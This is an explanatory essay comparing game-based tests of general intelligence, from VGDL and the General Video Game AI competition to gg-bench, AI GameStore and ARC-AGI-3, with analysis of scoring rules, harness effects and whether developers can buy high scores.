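VGDL made it possible to investigate the size of f empirically. In *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles* (2015), Nielsen, Barros and colleagues compared human-designed games, "mutated" versions of them and random games. To mutate a game, they gave each interaction rule a 25% chance of changing. They generated all the rules of the random games from scratch, within limits meant to avoid crashes and produce more interesting results.

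They discarded games in which no agent ever scored or won, and games that ran too slowly. This left 146 of 200 mutated games but only 65 of 400 random ones. They had already dropped two of the 20 designed games as too monotonous. Seven agents then played the remaining games for up to 800 time steps, with 50 milliseconds to choose each action. All had a forward model, a simulator in which an agent can try actions before committing to one. The table gives their average win rates.

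| Agent | Designed games | Mutated games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer, which prefers unvisited places | 44.7% | 30.6% | 25.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.7% |
| Genetic algorithm, which evolves a sequence of actions | 15.3% | 12.7% | 24.8% |
| One step ahead, with a rule of thumb | 11.1% | 18.7% | 20.3% |
| One step ahead, using only the score | 8.4% | 10.5% | 21.9% |
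| Random actions | 5.6% | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| No action | 5.6% | 9.6% | 18.5% |

On the designed games, Explorer won 39 percentage points more often than the agent that does nothing. The gap was 21 points on the mutated games and 7 on the random ones. The gap on the random games falls to about 1.2 points if the 335 discarded random games count as ties. Part of the gap on the designed games arose because Nielsen and colleagues wrote Explorer specifically for arcade games of this type.

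The order at the top also changed. Explorer easily beat tree search on the designed games. On the random ones it won slightly less often than tree search, though its average score was still higher after adjusting for the games' different scales. Besides diluting the test, random games may therefore change what it measures, because the ones that do separate agents may reward different abilities than the designed games do.

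A second study, *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* by Nielsen, Barros and colleagues, allows a rough estimate of f. It rated each game by how far a strong planning agent outperformed one that does nothing, with 1 as a perfect rating. Twelve of the 13 designed games were rated 1, and 30 of the 130 mutated games reached at least 0.95. Only four of the 400 random games rated above 0.5, which puts f at about 1% for random VGDL games, even for this easiest of comparisons. Telling apart two agents of similar ability would take still more games.

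The faults were mostly mundane. Objects moved off the screen, many rules never took effect, and some games could be won only in the first 50 time steps. Nielsen and colleagues then tried to evolve better games. In one game with a nearly perfect rating, the player wins by walking into a cog and dying, but loses if a randomly moving bat reaches the cog first. The rating was meant to favour skill, but because each agent played only six times, it sometimes rewarded luck.

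Schaul and colleagues suggest that a tester could automatically check games for playability and learnability, but a check that uses only a few plays lets bad games through, and more plays take longer. Even with six plays, evaluating 50 games could take over three hours. The check can also remove good games, because a game that no current program plays well may just be hard. When Nielsen and colleagues chose their designed games, they left out those that no algorithm played well, all of which were puzzles. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a test of general intelligence would need such games.

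Ludi had produced better games than these. One of Ludi's games, Yavalath, went on sale, according to *General Video Game Rule Generation*. Nielsen and colleagues attribute Ludi's success partly to the narrow range of board games it covers. As a compromise, Schaul and colleagues suggest breaking an existing game such as Super Mario Bros. into its components and building a language from them. The results for mutated games support the idea, since 23% of them separated the two agents almost perfectly, compared with 1% of the random games. But a language built this way will mostly produce games similar to the original.

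### Games written by a language model

A newer approach drops the formal language. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, asked OpenAI's o1 model to invent 1,000 two-player games and write the code for each. To build their benchmark, gg-bench, they first removed games that crashed, ran for too long or had far too many possible moves. For each remaining game, they trained an agent by having it play against itself, and saved copies at four stages. They kept the game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time, which directly tests whether skill matters.

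Only 126 games remained after filtering. That is a much higher yield than Nielsen and colleagues got from random rules, although the filters differ. The filtering also raised the share of number games from 20.3% to 36.7% and reduced the share of combat games from 31.1% to 9.4%. Verma and colleagues suspect that number games are easier to program correctly and that winning and losing are harder to define in combat games.

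The selection of games now depends on the model that writes them, as it previously depended on the language. When Verma and colleagues repeated the process with the weaker GPT-4o, only ten of 1,000 games survived, and eight of those were nearly identical to tic-tac-toe. They see this dependence as an advantage because stronger models should be able to write harder games whenever the current set becomes too easy. But scores on the old and new sets would then measure different things.

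Each model played 30 matches of every game against one of the trained agents. GPT-4o won 8.9% of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5%. The models trained to reason at length did much better, with 31.1% for o3-mini, 32.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36.3% for o1. The margins of error for these three overlap, so their order is uncertain. All the models were available in early 2025, so the results don't show what models could do by late 2026.

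### Narrow and disembodied tests

Schaul and colleagues accept that a test may cover only narrow aspects of intelligence if its language covers only a narrow range of games. They add that even games with simple rules can demand very different skills. One language could describe both Go and poker, and in 2011 they thought an agent that played both at a high level would arguably be more general than anything that existed then. They hold that a game implicitly tests intuition and creativity whenever these help a player win.

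This is a good answer to the objection that board games test only one skill, but it doesn't help with abilities that no game in the language rewards. Verma and colleagues note, for example, that two-player zero-sum games cannot test social intelligence as a whole. The 2013 version of VGDL supported only a single player.

Another objection is that intelligence requires a body that can sense its surroundings and act on them. Schaul and colleagues take no side on whether a body is necessary. They reply that the interpreter can be as complex as the tester likes and could contain a complete 3D game engine, such as Unity or Unreal, along with the artwork. Short descriptions could then produce first-person games in which an agent must interpret images and work out how its movements relate to the world around it.

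That would bring virtual bodies into the test, though it would not satisfy someone who insists on a physical body. It would also put most of each game's content into the engine, where it adds nothing to the description length. The engine's designers would then strongly influence which games count as simple. And because 3D games take much longer to compute than board games, they would receive less weight in any language that contained both. A tester who considers embodiment important would do better to use a language that contains only 3D games.

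## What happened when such tests were run

Schaul and Togelius later helped run a large test with unseen games. But neither that test nor the other benchmarks in this section drew games from a language according to their description length, which was the most distinctive part of the proposal. People wrote or adapted the games, and the benchmarks differ mainly in the information and resources available to an agent.

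### From Stanford to General Video Game AI

The forerunner of these tests was the General Game Playing Competition, which Stanford University started in 2005. Its organisers send each program the full rules of an unfamiliar game, give it time to study them, and then set a time limit for each move. Because a program has the rules, it can simulate the game. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 largely by simulating many games to the end and choosing moves that tended to turn out well. Schaul and colleagues wanted the agent to work out the rules by playing instead.

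After the Dagstuhl workshop, Schaul's 2013 paper on VGDL cited the 2011 proposal for the goal of using games to foster general AI. Schaul and Togelius then helped to organise the General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014 and used games written in VGDL.

Entrants submitted a program without knowing which games it would play. The program received the objects on the screen, the score and the available moves, but not the VGDL description. It had 40 milliseconds to choose each move and could use a forward model, the same kind of simulator that Nielsen and colleagues' agents used. The organisers based the final ranking on ten secret games with five levels each. For each game, they ranked the programs by wins, then by score and speed, and awarded points by rank, as in Formula One. A program's total is therefore a relative measure in the 2011 paper's sense, because it depends on which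 other programs enter. The winner, a tree-search program by Adrien Couëtoux, won about half of its plays.

The forward model makes hidden rules much less of an obstacle. A program can test what a sword does to a monster in the simulator before choosing its move in the real game, so the competition mostly tested fast planning. In 2017 the organisers added a learning track without the simulator, and a random agent outscored some of the entries. Agents in this track had a few minutes to practise on three levels of a game before the organisers scored them on two others, which is close to the 2011 proposal's split between learning and evaluation.

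In 2025 Yuchen Li and colleagues, including Togelius, built GVGAI-LLM, a test for language models, on the same software. The test shows each scene as a grid of text characters. The models of the time often made spatial and logical mistakes in games that require only basic planning.

A parallel line of work used the Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues, including Joel Veness, who also worked on Algorithmic IQ, introduced in 2012. It runs Atari 2600 games and gives an agent only the screen image and the score. Its creators tuned their agents on five games and tested them on 50 others, but later researchers usually trained and tested on the same games. By 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten a human reference score on all 57 games in the standard set. However, it trained separately on each game, and the game it learned most slowly took tens of billions of frames, or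 decades of continuous play at normal speed.

### Games that people enjoy

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, keep the idea of sampling games but want a representative sample of all the games that people design for each other. They object that a universal distribution would put most of its weight on games that nobody would build or enjoy, and the results for random VGDL games support this objection. José Hernández-Orallo, who had devised the anytime test with Dowe, is a co-author.

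Ying and colleagues started with 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and the online shop Steam. They kept popular, highly rated games that a language model judged suitable for a few minutes of play and easy to score. Another language model then wrote a simplified version of each of the remaining 100 games, and human players asked for changes until it worked well. Each game took about half an hour to produce. The selection leaves out games that need a lot of specific knowledge, such as poker, and they acknowledge that it covers only casual digital games.

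In the experiment, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models played all 100 games. They were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused the game every second while the model chose its next moves. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as the humans. Each model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and a scratchpad for notes. The best model reached 8.5% of the human median, and the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. Schaul and colleagues preferred games that keep running while the agent thinks, and the models would probably have done worse under that rule.

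The 8.5% figure depends heavily on how Ying and colleagues combined the scores. They raised any result below 1% of the human median to 1% and then took the geometric mean. Near-zero results lower a geometric mean much more than they lower a plain average, and the models scored below 1% on 30–40% of the games and typically 10–30% on the rest. Suppose a model scores 25% on 65 games and zero on the other 35. Its geometric mean is about 8% with the 1% floor, and would be below 4% with a floor of 0.1%. Its plain average, the kind the 2011 measure uses, is about 16%.

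The strongest models in the experiment, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all date from 2025. Scores on another set of unfamiliar games rose so much during 2026 that the 8.5% is poor evidence about current models.

### ARC-AGI-3

Those games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The foundation is a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up in 2024. The benchmark closely matches the 2011 proposal in one respect: an agent faces games it has never seen, without being told the rules or the goal. But the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), cites neither the 2011 proposal nor VGDL, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

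Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and selecting a cell. Nothing moves while it thinks. The designers avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so that a player needs only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and other agents. Of the 135 games, the foundation has published 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and reserves 55 for a competition.

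The foundation relied on designers and testers to avoid the kind of meaningless games that random VGDL rules produced. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for the easy opening levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level. Altogether, 486 people tested 414 candidates. The designers also used description length, but as a check on novelty. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

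If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)², with h/a capped at 1.15. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the foundation stops an agent at five times the human median, when it can score at most about 4%.

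Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has 1/15 of the weight and the last has 5/15. This is the reverse of the 2011 weighting, in which the simplest games count most. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, so efficiency on the easy levels cannot make up for failing the hard ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

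The two tests also penalize different things. On ARC-AGI-3, every exploratory move lowers the score, but thinking does not. Under the 2011 rules, thinking uses up the agent's limited time, and a mistake in the learning phase has no penalty beyond the time it takes. An agent that deliberated for an hour to save a single move would do well on ARC-AGI-3 but could run out of time under the 2011 rules.

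### One model, two scores

At launch, the best model on the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The alternative, a "provider adapter", uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. The December figures below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

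| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI had complained in July that the standard test's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Keeping the reasoning and turning on compression tripled the model's score. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

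For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. Constantin also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. This is still a large improvement for two months, and it cannot be due to the adapter.

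Comparing scores from different setups can also reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard harness, but Astra appears to lead if its 100% from another setup is compared with Fable's 81.2%.

Under the 2011 definitions, the agent is the whole program, so GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses is two agents, and a score belongs to the model and the harness together. The standard harness treats all models alike but takes away memory that some of them normally have. The adapter gives a better idea of what a developer's full system can do but makes developers harder to compare. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately, on the grounds that they measure different things.

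Outsiders have built more elaborate harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without this harness and 95.4% with it. Part of the gain comes from second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The games were also public, so a designer could have tailored a harness to them.

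The foundation had seen that such gains can transfer poorly. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Some of the skill in a specialised harness comes from the people who built it.

The competition on the fully private games comes closer to the 2011 time budget, because programs have to run offline on limited hardware and the time an agent spends computing counts towards a limit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents tried short sequences of moves and saved reusable code, confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%.

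The main leaderboard's score does not account for the cost of the model's thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. Its run at medium effort scored only 38.6% but cost more, $48,090, because the model made more moves and each move required another call to it. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game costs less than a tenth of a cent, although the price of a commercial model covers far more than electricity.

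GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a step change in what leading models can do, but not artificial general intelligence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

### Can a developer buy a high score?

Chollet had raised a more basic objection in 2019, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can raise it by building knowledge into a program or by training the program for long enough. Agent57's decades of Atari practice are an example of the second method. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. The formula for this relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so, like universal intelligence, it cannot be computed exactly.

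The 2011 procedure answers part of the objection. No one can program opening moves for a game that does not exist yet, and the time budget T limits how long an agent can practise a game once the tester has drawn it. But the budget starts only when the test does, so earlier training does not count against it. If the game language is published, a developer could generate a million games from it, train a model on them, and enter the test with a model that already has much of the relevant knowledge.

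The foundation believes something like this happened to the two earlier versions of its benchmark, which used static puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' correct numerical code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests the model had seen such puzzles in training, but it is not strong evidence that Google had targeted the test.

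For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the secret games different from the public ones, and it tries to keep specially prepared systems off its main leaderboard. The 2011 procedure lacks the first defence, because its practice and test games would come from the same distribution. Schaul and colleagues already favoured holding several competitions with different languages, which would help if each language stayed secret until the test began.

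A defender of the 2011 measure could reply that preparation is not cheating if the game description language is broad enough, because an agent that has trained for every kind of game is general. That is fair if the goal is to learn what a system can do when it meets a new game. It does not satisfy Chollet, who wants to know how much knowledge and experience the ability required. ARC-AGI-3 only partly meets that standard, since it counts an agent's actions within a game but not the data and computing used to train the model.

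### How the tests compare

The 2011 proposal is the only test in the table that draws its games from a formal language.

| Test | Choice of games | Rules given to the agent? | Budget | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 proposal | random draw that favours short, fast games | no | computing time per game, including learning | plain average |
| Stanford competition | organisers' selection | yes, in full | time before the game and for each move | points totalled over matches |
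| General Video Game AI, 2014 | secret games written in VGDL | no, but a simulator | 40 milliseconds per move | points for rank in each game |
| Arcade Learning Environment | commercial Atari games | no | usually frames of play | usually the mean or median, relative to a reference score |
| AI GameStore | adaptations of popular games | a description | two minutes of game time | geometric mean, relative to the human median |
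| ARC-AGI-3 | original games that designers tested on people | no | actions, up to five times the human median | average of squared action efficiency, with more weight on later levels |
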